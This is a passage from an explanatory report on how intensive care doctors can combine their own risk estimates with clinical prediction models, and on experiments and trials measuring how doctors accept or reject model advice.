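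Probabilities have the same problem, even if the doctor and the model are both perfectly calibrated. Suppose the doctor gives 200 patients a 10% risk of kidney injury, and 20 of them develop it. The model gives 100 patients a 40% risk, and 40 of them develop it. Twenty patients belong to both groups. These totals are possible whether none of those 20 patients develop the injury or all of them do. Good calibration therefore doesn't limit what the true risk could be among the patients they disagree about.

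In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied fixed rules that turn two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, such as averaging them or following the most confident party. They proved that any such rule, unless it almost always follows the same party, is less accurate than the worst party alone in some sets of cases. Nobody can therefore guarantee that combining estimates will work without knowing how the parties' errors are related, which usually requires a record of both estimates and the outcomes. The theorem doesn't imply that combining estimates usually fails.

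The theorem allows one exception, which is to follow a calibrated party that is completely certain. A 95% probability is not enough, because it may be far off among patients for whom the other party disagrees. This supports overruling a model because of a decisive fact, such as a blocked catheter that explains the low urine output, but not just because the doctor feels very sure.

### Combining two probabilities

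If the hospital has reason to trust both estimates, the doctor can combine them using *log-odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and the log-odds, written L(p), are the natural logarithm of the odds:

L(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so they add to the log-odds. The calculation starts from the base rate, which is how often the event happens among similar patients, and adds what each party's evidence contributes:

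L(combined) = L(base) + w₁[L(doctor) − L(base)] + w₂[L(model) − L(base)]

The weights w₁ and w₂ are 1 if the doctor and the model have independent evidence, and usually lower if they share some. The base rate below is 12%, the share of patients who developed kidney injury in the Leuven study of the AKIpredictor.

| | Probability | Log-odds | Shift from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 12% | −1.99 | – |
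| Doctor | 10% | −2.20 | −0.20 |
| Model | 40% | −0.41 | +1.59 |

With full weights, the combined log-odds are −1.99 − 0.20 + 1.59 = −0.60, a probability of about 35%. With weights of one half, they are −1.30, or about 21%. The full-weight result is much closer to the model's figure than to the doctor's because the doctor's 10% is near the base rate. On this calculation, the examination provided only slight evidence against kidney injury, while the model's prediction reflected strong evidence for it.

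The full-weight result depends heavily on the base rate. Most of the Leuven patients were admitted for planned care, and kidney injury is probably more common in septic shock. If the rate among patients like this woman were 25% (an invented figure), the doctor's 10% would be fairly strong evidence against injury, and full weights would give 18%. If the rate were 40%, the model's figure would add nothing, so the combined estimate would stay at the doctor's 10%.

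Adding the two log-odds would give the doctor about 7%, lower than either estimate. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) explains that the sum counts the base rate twice, since both estimates already include it. When the base rate is unknown, the paper multiplies the sum by a factor that controls how strongly the estimates reinforce each other.

Both figures also need to be calibrated before the doctor combines them. If the hospital's records showed that only 25% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% developed the injury, the doctor should enter 25% for the model. Combining the two figures at full weight, again with the Leuven base rate, would then give 21%.

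### Evidence counted twice

The doctor and the model have probably both used this woman's lactate and blood pressure, so adding their full shifts would count that evidence twice. The correct combined estimate depends on whether the shared evidence raises or lowers the estimate, as these invented cases show. The cases assume that the rest of the doctor's evidence is independent of the rest of the model's.

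| Effect of the shared evidence on the odds of injury | Correct combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Doubles them | 21% |
| None | 35% |
| Halves them | 52% |

In the last case, the doctor and the model have both allowed for the same reassuring evidence, such as a normal blood test. Counting it only once raises the estimate above both of theirs. Half weights would give 21% in all three cases, which is about right if the shared evidence is worrying but far too low if it is reassuring.

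*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains why no choice of weights fully solves the problem of double counting shared information. A decision-maker sees only each forecaster's final figure, so any weight applies to both the shared and the private information behind it. A lower weight reduces the double counting but also discards some of the forecaster's private information.

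With half weights, the base rate cancels out of the formula, and the result is the average of the two log-odds. This is a reasonable fallback for a doctor who doesn't know the base rate or the overlap. But it always gives an estimate between 10% and 40%, even when the evidence justifies one outside that range.

### Estimating the weights from past cases

A hospital could replace these guesses with measured weights by having doctors write down their estimates before they see the model's, then recording what happened to the patients. Logistic regression would find the weights that best fit the outcomes. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) describes a version for choices between two answers. Each party's confidence counts as positive if it chose one answer and negative if it chose the other, and the fitted weight reflects how accurate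 and well calibrated that party has been.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) made such a calculation for radiology in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without a model's predictions. The model alone had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A regression that combined the model's prediction with a radiologist's estimate reached 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the model lacked. The radiologists' estimates in this regression were made with access to the patient's clinical history, whereas the model used only the image.

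The 0.88 may be slightly optimistic, because it comes from the same cases used to estimate the weights. The study also measured accuracy against the average opinion of five specialists rather than what later happened to the patients. An intensive care unit would have a clearer outcome to predict but fewer cases. In the Leuven study, only 30 patients developed kidney injury, too few to estimate the weights precisely.

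Some models give only an alarm, which the doctor has to combine with their own estimate of the probability. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) covers the reverse case, in which a person names a category and a model gives probabilities. Its method combines the two using a table of how often the person's labels have been right and wrong for each true category. In image classification tests, this improved accuracy even when the model was less accurate than the person.

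The same approach works for an alarm. The sepsis model described earlier raised an alarm for 26% of patients with sepsis and 2% of those without it, so an alarm multiplies the odds of sepsis by 13. A doctor who had put the risk at 3% should move to about 29% after an alarm, and to about 2% if there is none. These estimates hold only if the model performs equally well in patients whose doctors think sepsis unlikely. The original Epic model performed worse in such patients in Michigan, where alarms that came before doctors suspected anything barely changed the odds.

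### From an estimate to a decision

A higher estimate matters only if it changes what the doctor does. Suppose the invented patient is on an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, and the alternative is slightly less effective against her infection. Let B be the benefit of switching if she would otherwise develop kidney injury, H the harm of switching if she would not, and p the probability of injury on the present plan. Switching is better on average when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

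pB > (1 − p)H, which rearranges to p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%, and if they are equal, it is 50%. Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, trace this reasoning to Pauker and Kassirer's 1970s model, which also covers when to order a test.

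| Threshold | Doctor alone (10%) | Half weights (21%) | Full weights (35%) | Model alone (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Switch | Switch | Switch | Switch |
| 20% | Don't switch | Switch | Switch | Switch |
| 30% | Don't switch | Don't switch | Switch | Switch |
| 50% | Don't switch | Don't switch | Don't switch | Don't switch |

Both combined estimates change the doctor's decision at a threshold of 20%, and neither does at 50%. The choice between half and full weights affects the decision only when the threshold is between 21% and 35%. For a harmless precaution with a threshold of 5%, the doctor should act regardless of the conflicting prediction.

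The expected gain from switching is (p − threshold) × (B + H), where p is the doctor's estimate, so a wrong choice near the threshold does little harm on average. With H = 1 and B = 4, the threshold is 20%, and a doctor who keeps the first antibiotic gives up an expected gain of 0.05 at an estimate of 21%, compared with 0.75 at 35%.

The kidney model can't supply B or H. Trials are a better guide than predictions to whether the switch protects the kidneys. How bad kidney injury is compared with a weaker antibiotic depends partly on what the patient cares about. Doctors seldom state a threshold. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* reports a study of British general practitioners, whose national guidance is based on a referral threshold of 3%. Only four of the 94 who left comments mentioned that threshold. Others may have known it without saying so,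 but the guidance itself uses age limits and doesn't state the number.

### When a test or a short wait is better

A doctor who is unsure how much to trust the model can often look for more evidence. For example, a quick test might be positive in 80% of patients who will develop kidney injury and in 20% of those who won't. With H = 1 and B = 4 as before, the table shows the net benefit for 100 similar patients if doctors switch the antibiotic for all of them, or only for those with a positive test. Switching it for nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

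| Estimated risk | Switch for all | Test, then switch if positive | Advantage of testing over the better of all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −50 | 14 | 14 |
| 21% | 5 | 51 | 46 |
| 35% | 75 | 99 | 24 |
| 40% | 100 | 116 | 16 |

The test is most valuable at 21%, close to the threshold, where the two decisions are nearly equally good without it. It is also worthwhile at the doctor's 10% and the model's 40% if it harms each patient less than about a seventh as much as a needless switch would. In that case, the doctor can order it without deciding which estimate is right. Repeating a measurement that both estimates already include would be less valuable than calculated here, because it would add less new information.

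Waiting two hours to see how the patient's urine output develops is also a test, and its main drawback is delay. Suppose the wait is as informative as the test, but the delay means that switching brings a benefit of 3 instead of 4. At an estimated risk of 21%, waiting still scores higher than switching at once (35 against 5), but at 40% it scores lower (84 against 100). A doctor who gave the model's figure most of the weight should therefore not wait.

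Réa-Neto and Vieira similarly recommend that intensive care doctors ask what would change the treatment in the next few hours and choose tests accordingly. They acknowledge that nobody has shown how much this reduces diagnostic error.

### Is an implausible output a sign of error?

Doctors can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, to judge when a prediction as surprising as 40% is likely to be a mistake. Suppose that 50 of a model's 1,000 outputs are faulty, because of bad inputs or a patient unlike those in its training data, and that 30 of those 50 surprise the doctor. The probability that a surprising output is faulty then also depends on how often the sound outputs surprise the doctor. All the figures are invented.

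| Sound outputs that surprise the doctor | Surprising outputs that are sound | Surprising outputs that are faulty | Chance that a surprising output is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of 950 | 19 | 30 | 61% |
| 4% of 950 | 38 | 30 | 44% |
| 20% of 950 | 190 | 30 | 14% |

A surprising output is good evidence of error only when the doctor's expectations are reliable, meaning that sound outputs rarely surprise the doctor. The three rows also lead to different estimates for the invented patient. If the estimate should stay at 10% after a faulty output and rise to 35% after a sound one, the weighted averages are just under 20%, 24% and 32%. At a treatment threshold of 20%, only the doctor with the most reliable expectations should leave the antibiotic unchanged, and even then the decision is close.

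The doctor should discount a prediction for the model's errors only once. If the hospital used past cases to estimate how much weight the model's predictions deserve, that weight already reflects how often the model was wrong, including when its output was faulty. The doctor should lower the weight further for an odd-looking prediction only if such predictions have been wrong more often than the rest.

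*Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) describes a model that a hospital in Beijing used to predict whether patients with brain injuries would regain consciousness, based on brain scans and a few clinical details. Doctors had scored eight patients below 7 on a 23-point scale of consciousness, low enough for a family to be legally entitled to withdraw life support. Despite these scores, all eight regained consciousness, and the model had predicted seven of the recoveries.

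The case shows that doctors would have been wrong to dismiss every surprising prediction. It doesn't show how often such predictions are right, because it counts only patients who recovered. A doctor would also need to know how many low-scoring patients never recovered although the model predicted they would. The doctors' scores measured signs of consciousness at the time rather than forecasting recovery.

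Doctors often test a model's output by asking whether a plausible bodily mechanism could produce it. Réa-Neto and Vieira value this as a check on whether a diagnosis fits the patient's signs, their timing and the response to treatment, but they add that plausibility doesn't confirm a diagnosis and that researchers have not formally evaluated it as a diagnostic tool. Trials overturned tight glucose control and large ventilator breaths even though both had plausible mechanisms, which is another reason for caution.

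Doctors have much more reason to suspect a prediction that depends on a reading they know is misleading, such as low urine output caused by a blocked catheter, than one that is merely surprising.

### Discounting too much or too little

*Egocentric advice discounting* is the tendency to give other people's advice less weight than one's own opinion. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) tested for it in general practitioners, using descriptions of hypothetical patients and estimates from a validated cancer risk calculator. On average, the doctors weighted the algorithm's estimates and their own equally, and the algorithm's influence did not fall much when the two conflicted. An algorithm should get more than equal weight if it is much more accurate than the doctor, and less if it is less accurate.

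The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the model too little weight. Seeing its predictions narrowed the gap between their estimates and the model's by 18%, but did not make their estimates more accurate on average. Agarwal and colleagues found that the predictions helped when the radiologist was uncertain or when the model was confident that an abnormality was absent. They did harm when the radiologist was confident that nothing was wrong or when the model's prediction was in the middle of the range.

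Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the model too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Treating the two as independent can lead someone to abandon a correct decision. Giving the model too little weight can't explain the harm. A radiologist who allowed for the overlap but moved only part of the way towards the correct combined estimate might miss some necessary changes of mind, but every change would be in the right direction.

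People may also give a model too little weight because they overrate their own judgement. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested how people respond to AI advice when it gives no probability and they don't know how reliable the system is. Participants leaned on their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. According to the paper, useful advice loses some of its value if the most confident people give their own view the most weight and their confidence is misplaced.

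Doctors can also make the opposite mistake. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that, on cases an AI system had got wrong, clinicians diagnosed 63% correctly on their own but only 53% when they saw the system's output. Some loss is unavoidable, because anyone who gives a good model proper weight will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. The result therefore shows how much wrong outputs can lower diagnostic accuracy, but not that the clinicians trusted the system too much overall.

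### Sorting tasks by accuracy and overlap

If doctors combine evidence imperfectly, a hospital has to consider whether they should see a model's predictions at all. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, sort tasks by how accurate the model is and by how much of its information the human already has. They define the value of a source of information, v, as the largest reduction in expected losses that a perfect user could get from it. For a doctor with information H, a model's output A is worth only what it adds:

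v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

A modestly accurate model with information the doctor lacks may add far more than a very accurate model that repeats what the doctor knows. Imagine a disease that affects 1% of patients and should be treated when its probability exceeds 20%. If the doctor's findings and the model's evidence each multiply the odds by 10, either alone raises the probability to about 9%, which is too low to treat. Together, if they are independent, they raise it to about 50%.

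Amin and colleagues compare this added value with a *behavioural penalty*, the loss from using the output badly. Showing a doctor the model's output does harm when the penalty is larger than the added value. They assume that people always treat the model's information as independent of their own and work out who should decide as the model improves.

| Shared information | Weak model | Better model | Much better model |
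|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Human with model | Human with model | Model alone |
| Some | Human alone | Human with model | Model alone |
| Most | Human alone | Human alone or model alone | Model alone |

Every row of the table ends with the model alone because the framework assumes that the model improves but people never learn to use it better. Seeing an informative output could never make a perfect user's decisions worse. Training doctors to allow for the information they share with the model would therefore extend the range of tasks on which the two should work together.

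Medical Economics reports a stronger claim from an essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026, that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together, so doctors who correct its errors are likely to make results worse. The X-ray experiment partly supports this, since Agarwal and colleagues found that most cases were best left to either the radiologist alone or the model alone, and few to a radiologist who had seen the model's prediction. But their regression combining the radiologists' assessments with the model's predictions was more accurate than the model alone, so the radiologists did have something to add, and the loss came from how they used the prediction.

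The essay's argument also depends on the model being consistently better than doctors, which nobody has shown for kidney injury in intensive care. In Leuven, the doctors ranked patients by risk at least as well as the AKIpredictor, and adding its estimates to theirs did not improve the ranking. This suggests that the doctors and the model had much of the same information, although the study was small. For such a task, the framework gives some support for having doctors record their own estimates before they see the model's output, but little for leaving the decision to the model.

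### Where the arithmetic fails

All these calculations need an estimate of how good the model is. A doctor with no local record of its performance could guess the probability that the model is worthless in this hospital. If the guess is 50%, averaging the doctor's 10% with the full-weight 35% gives about 23%. If the guess is 90%, the weighted average is about 13%. At a treatment threshold of 20%, the decision depends entirely on the guess, and giving the result as a percentage makes it look better founded than it is.

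Unusual patients cause a similar problem even where the hospital has a good record. A model might merit a high weight after planned heart surgery but almost none for this woman, and the hospital may have too few patients like her to estimate a separate weight. The doctor then has to choose between an average weight that may not apply to her and a personal judgement about how she differs from other patients.

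The model's advice to give her no more fluid comes without a probability, but the doctor can still work out how reliable such advice would have to be to justify a change. Suppose the doctor is 70% sure that the bolus is the better choice, has good reason for that figure, and considers the two possible mistakes equally serious. Contrary advice from an independent recommender that picked the better treatment 60% of the time would lower the doctor's confidence to 61%, which still favours the bolus. The recommender would have to be right more than 70% of the time to reverse the decision.

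No hospital can calculate that figure for fluid and vasopressor doses from its records, because nobody knows which choice would have been better for each past patient.

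## What do intensive care doctors do when a model contradicts them?

In simulations, intensive care doctors rejected most treatment advice that experts considered dangerous. They also rejected some advice that experts considered acceptable, and many followed one part of a recommendation while refusing another. These experiments don't show whether doctors can recognise advice that is unusual but right. Few trials of such systems on real wards have found that they reduce deaths.

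A doctor who disagrees with a model can make a mistake by following advice that is worse than their own plan or by rejecting advice that is better. Researchers can detect either mistake only if they know whether the advice or the doctor's plan was better. They can usually learn this for a prediction but seldom for a dose of fluid or vasopressor, which limits what most of these experiments can show.

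### Dangerous advice in a simulated unit

Festor and colleagues ran their experiment in a simulation suite at Imperial College London, with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 cases. For each case, the doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen, and then prescribed again. The doctors also said whether they wanted a second opinion, usually from a senior colleague, and whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

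The researchers told the doctors that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it prospectively. In fact there was no system, and they had written all the recommendations themselves. In 76 cases the advice was unsafe, meaning an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both treatments. One unsafe recommendation would have sharply raised the vasopressor dose for a patient with leaky, infected heart valves and high blood pressure.

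| | Safe advice (152 cases) | Unsafe advice (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, 57% after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. Only the rise after unsafe advice was statistically significant. Junior doctors asked for help much more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they stopped unsafe advice.

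In 92% of the unsafe cases, the doctor either stopped the advice or asked for a second opinion, which would probably have stopped it. In about six cases, the doctor did neither. The study's abstract compares this 92% with 29% for safe advice, but the 29% leaves out requests for a second opinion. Including them would raise it to between 36% and 65%. Leaving them out of both figures gives a fairer comparison of 83% with 29%, which still shows that doctors could tell safe from unsafe advice fairly well.

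The 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped could matter more in practice than the 83% of unsafe ones, because a third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe and a usable model would give unsafe advice far less often. If 20 of a model's 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would stop about 17 of them at the rates in the experiment, but they would also stop about 284 of the 980 safe ones. Stopping safe advice is not always a mistake, since the doctor's own plan may be just as good. But if the model's safe advice were usually better than the doctor's plan, most of its benefit could be lost this way.

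Doctors changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the group's earlier experiment with 86 doctors, also found that advice shifted doses. The researchers measured influence as how far doctors moved from their first prescription towards the advice, as a share of the gap between the two. This share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. So unsafe advice may still have pulled doctors' own doses towards it, even though they would usually have stopped a machine from giving the unsafe dose. The doctors whose doses moved most after unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, so a colleague might have corrected some of these changes.

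In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to persuade a doctor who had rejected the advice to accept it. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted the unsafe dose. Two doctors are enough to show that a colleague can talk a doctor into following bad advice, but too few to show how often it would happen on a ward.

### What the doctors looked at

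The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Doctors looked at the advice screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself.

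The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, such as a ranking of the most influential inputs. These drew an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. That difference could be due to chance, but with only 19 doctors, the study could easily have missed a real one. The doctors rated the explanations as fairly useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of each kind were unrelated to how often they had looked at it.

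Festor and colleagues also found that doctors did not look back at the chart, monitor or patient more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The doctors seem to have noticed that the dose was wrong without investigating why. That is enough to reject an extreme dose. But if the model contradicts a doctor because it used a test result the doctor missed, the doctor would have to look at the data again to find it. Eye movements are an imperfect guide to thought, though, and a doctor who has just read a chart may not need to look at it again.

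### What "unsafe" meant

The researchers designed the unsafe doses so that most clinicians would find them inappropriate, and a panel of intensive care specialists checked them. The researchers could therefore detect when doctors followed bad advice, provided the panel had judged the doses correctly. They accept that using extreme doses may have made doctors look better at stopping unsafe advice than they would be with subtler errors.

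The experiment could not show whether doctors rejected good advice, because nobody knew whether any safe recommendation was better than the dose the doctor had chosen, and no recommendation was both unusual and known to be right. A panel's opinion can't establish that a recommendation is right. Before the NICE-SUGAR trial, a panel might well have objected to advice to relax tight glucose control, although the trial later supported that advice.

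The model's advice to give the invented patient more vasopressor and no further fluid would probably have counted as safe in this experiment, because many doctors would accept it. The high rate at which doctors stopped unsafe advice is therefore weak evidence of how well her doctor would judge this recommendation.

The suite was also easier than a ward because the doctors had no time pressure or other patients, and they made one decision per patient instead of adjusting treatment as the patient responded. They had to name exact hourly doses, whereas intensive care doctors normally set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the dose.

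### Following part of the advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues used recommendations from a real model. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from more recent Boston records and showed its advice to 24 intensive care clinicians at a group of US academic hospitals. Most were senior doctors, and the others were trainees or advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat four past patients, the first without advice and the other three with it.

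The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what doctors had most often done for similar patients. In one case, similar to that of the invented patient, a 76-year-old woman on a ventilator had low blood pressure, and the model recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluid. Most of the senior doctors who assessed her without the model's advice chose more fluid and no change in vasopressor.

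Clinicians who saw the model's advice matched it on both treatments in about 42% of cases, compared with 33% for those who had not seen it. Agreement with the usual choice of senior doctors was 50% with the advice and 63% without it. Both differences could be due to chance. Of the 36 decisions in which clinicians saw the advice and departed from the usual choice, only six matched the model on both treatments.

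In the recordings, seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the advice in every decision. Three either accepted a recommendation completely or rejected it, depending on how sure they were of their own view, and two accepted at least part of the advice every time. The other twelve did what the researchers call negotiating, which might mean accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, changing the amount, or giving the fluid first and waiting a couple of hours before starting the vasopressor. They were more willing to do this when the patient seemed stable.

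Negotiating seems sensible, and Sivaraman and colleagues consider it the closest of the four patterns to appropriate use. But a model of this kind estimates the value of a combination of doses. If the invented patient's doctor withheld the bolus but did not raise the vasopressor, the patient would receive a treatment that neither the doctor nor the model had recommended, and her blood pressure might stay too low. Partial acceptance also means that counting accepted and rejected recommendations is a poor way to measure a model's influence.

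Advice could affect clinicians even when they rejected it. Some who ignored the model became less confident in their own plan. One said the advice made them consider starting a vasopressor, when they would normally have just given the patient a bolus. Clinicians also rated cases as harder when they saw a chart of the model's alternatives than when they had no advice. But they all saw the displays in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have contributed to that result.

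Seniority did not seem to explain who relied on the model. Both clinicians who accepted some of its advice every time were senior doctors, and two of the seven who ignored its advice were not senior.

### The evidence clinicians asked for

Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. If the model disagreed with them about fluid, one would do an ultrasound scan and raise the patient's legs, which briefly returns blood to the heart and shows whether the circulation responds. Clinicians considered such findings more reliable than anything in the model's data.

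Eight clinicians expected the model to follow treatment guidelines and became suspicious when it did not. One objected that doctors "never jump straight to vasopressors". Others compared the advice with their own habits, and some dismissed the model because they thought it had learned from less skilled doctors. Disagreement with guidelines is a fair reason for caution but does not prove the advice is wrong.

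Clinicians also wanted evidence about the model as a whole. They most often suggested a randomised trial of whether its advice improved care, while others would have accepted hospital records showing that patients did better when clinicians followed the advice. One clinician suggested checking whether the model agreed with the clinician's own decisions 95% of the time. A model that passed this test might save the clinician work but could seldom correct a mistake. Even those who wanted a trial said that good results would not replace their judgement about an individual patient.

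This experiment could not detect either mistake, because nobody knew which treatment was best for any of the four patients. The clinicians also lacked the bedside information they valued, so they might have agreed with the model more or less often on a real ward.

### Rejecting correct predictions

Researchers can study the rejection of good advice more easily when the advice is a prediction. In *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust*, Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024) showed 47 critical care doctors in Israel three real cases, each with a model's prediction about bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood). All the predictions were accurate, so every disagreement was a rejection of good advice. Some doctors disagreed with all three.

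The researchers showed some doctors the ten inputs that mattered most to the model, many of which doctors don't normally use for this purpose. They showed the others familiar measurements with their normal ranges. The display made no difference to how often doctors agreed with the predictions, but those who saw the model's top inputs reported trusting the model less.

Because no prediction was wrong, the experiment could not detect doctors following bad advice, and a doctor who agreed with everything would have got a perfect score. The doctors also did not record an opinion before seeing the prediction, so a doctor who agreed with the model may have been persuaded by it or may have already reached the same conclusion.

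*Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model* reports a test that avoided both problems, although the participants were emergency doctors. Twenty doctors each estimated the probability of bacteraemia for 100 past patients, before and after seeing a model's prediction. Across all the cases, 12% of patients had bacteraemia. The doctors' AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.70, but the model alone scored 0.77, so they would have ranked these patients better by copying the model.

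The researchers could detect both mistakes in that experiment because they knew which patients had bacteraemia and what the doctors had thought beforehand. However, the change in AUROC shows only that the model's predictions helped more than they harmed, but not how often a wrong prediction made a good estimate worse. The doctors also worked from records, and seeing the patients might have improved their own estimates.

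### Sepsis alerts on real wards

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning model that alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that it produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five US hospitals. After each alert, the system prompts a clinician to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it. Clinicians entered a response to 89% of alerts, and to 73% within three hours. The paper puts the typical response rate for such systems at 6% to 45%, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff.

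Clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so responding to an alert often didn't mean agreeing with it. The model may have been wrong about the other patients, or the clinicians may have missed some cases. These figures can't show which, because they count an alert as correct only if the clinician confirmed sepsis.

Henry and colleagues also interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at one of the hospitals, and eight of the 20 worked in critical care. None fully understood how the model worked, and some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed limits. They did not think knowing the reasons for a particular alert would change their decisions. They had come to trust the system by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and learning how its developers had tested it.

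The doctors said they relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with an alert. They described the system as a second pair of eyes that could draw their attention to a patient but did not decide the diagnosis. These are self-reports, and the eye-tracking study is a reason not to rely on self-reports alone. The interviews also took place at a hospital where the system was popular, so the answers may not apply where staff distrust it.

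The design of TREWS probably prevented many disagreements. In response to early feedback from staff, the developers made it wait for a sign of organ failure before sending an alert, so that doctors could verify the problem at the bedside. This made alerts easier to accept but gave up some of the early warning a model might provide. Clinicians said that trial evidence could persuade them to act before a patient had symptoms, as could the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

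*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) compared outcomes for 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

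This result is consistent with the idea that rejecting or neglecting a correct alert leads to deaths, but does not prove it. Doctors confirm sepsis fastest when it is obvious, and patients with puzzling symptoms may be harder to treat however the doctor responds to the alert. The comparison included only patients who had sepsis, so it could not detect harm from following false alarms, and it did not compare hospitals with and without the system. Some of the researchers had ties to Bayesian Health, the company that markets TREWS, so an independent trial would be valuable.

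### Kidney alerts that did not help

Research on alerts for acute kidney injury shows that comparisons without random assignment can mislead. These alerts usually apply a simple rule to blood levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* cites ten non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. The three earlier randomised trials it cites were less encouraging, and some groups of patients did worse with alerts.

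One of those trials, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six US hospitals to an alert or usual care. Within two weeks, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the usual-care group.

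Festor and colleagues cite a kidney alert that worsened outcomes as a warning about moving from past records to real patients. In the alert's trial, the harm appeared only at the two non-teaching hospitals, which treated about one in eight of the patients. Chance can produce such a result when researchers look at several groups, but a difference this large deserves attention. The measured changes in care did not explain the extra deaths.

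The alerts probably did not give doctors false information, because they reported a change that a blood test had already shown. Any harm from the alerts would have come from what staff did in response or what they neglected while responding. A doctor can therefore accept a correct output and still make the patient worse. The trial could detect the overall effect of showing alerts, but not whether any particular doctor was right to follow or ignore one.

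*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Alerts changed what doctors did. Patients whose doctors received them were more likely to have dialysis and to see a kidney specialist, and less likely to receive certain painkillers that can harm the kidneys. Some of these changes may have helped. Fewer patients' kidney injuries got worse, but alerts were not associated with fewer deaths.

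### Randomised trials in intensive care

Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, searched for every randomised trial of systems meant to influence doctors' decisions in adult intensive care. They found ten trials up to November 2025, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI systems and five tested other computerised decision support.

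In eight of the ten trials, at least one measure of the care process improved, such as how early staff recognised deterioration or how closely they followed a protocol, but these are only surrogate measures. Most trials showed no consistent effect on patients' outcomes. Only two reported fewer deaths, one with a model that predicts sepsis and the other with a machine-learning early-warning system.

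Shimabukuro, Barton and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of a machine learning-based severe sepsis prediction algorithm*, randomly assigned 142 intensive care patients in San Francisco. In the group monitored by the new algorithm, six patients (9%) died, compared with 16 (21%) of the others. This is weak evidence that the algorithm reduces deaths, because a few more or fewer deaths in either group would have changed the result considerably. Much larger trials would have to confirm a benefit of that size before doctors relied on it.

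The trials therefore suggest that decision support can change what intensive care staff do, and that deaths have occasionally fallen afterwards. They give no general reason to follow a model that contradicts the doctor, but they are not evidence that doctors are right to overrule one either. Deaths may not fall in a trial because the advice is poor, because doctors ignore good advice, or because following it makes little difference. To tell these apart, researchers would need a record of what each doctor planned, what the system recommended and what the doctor then did. Munoz and colleagues found that reports of the trials often gave incomplete information about how staff and the AI systems interacted.

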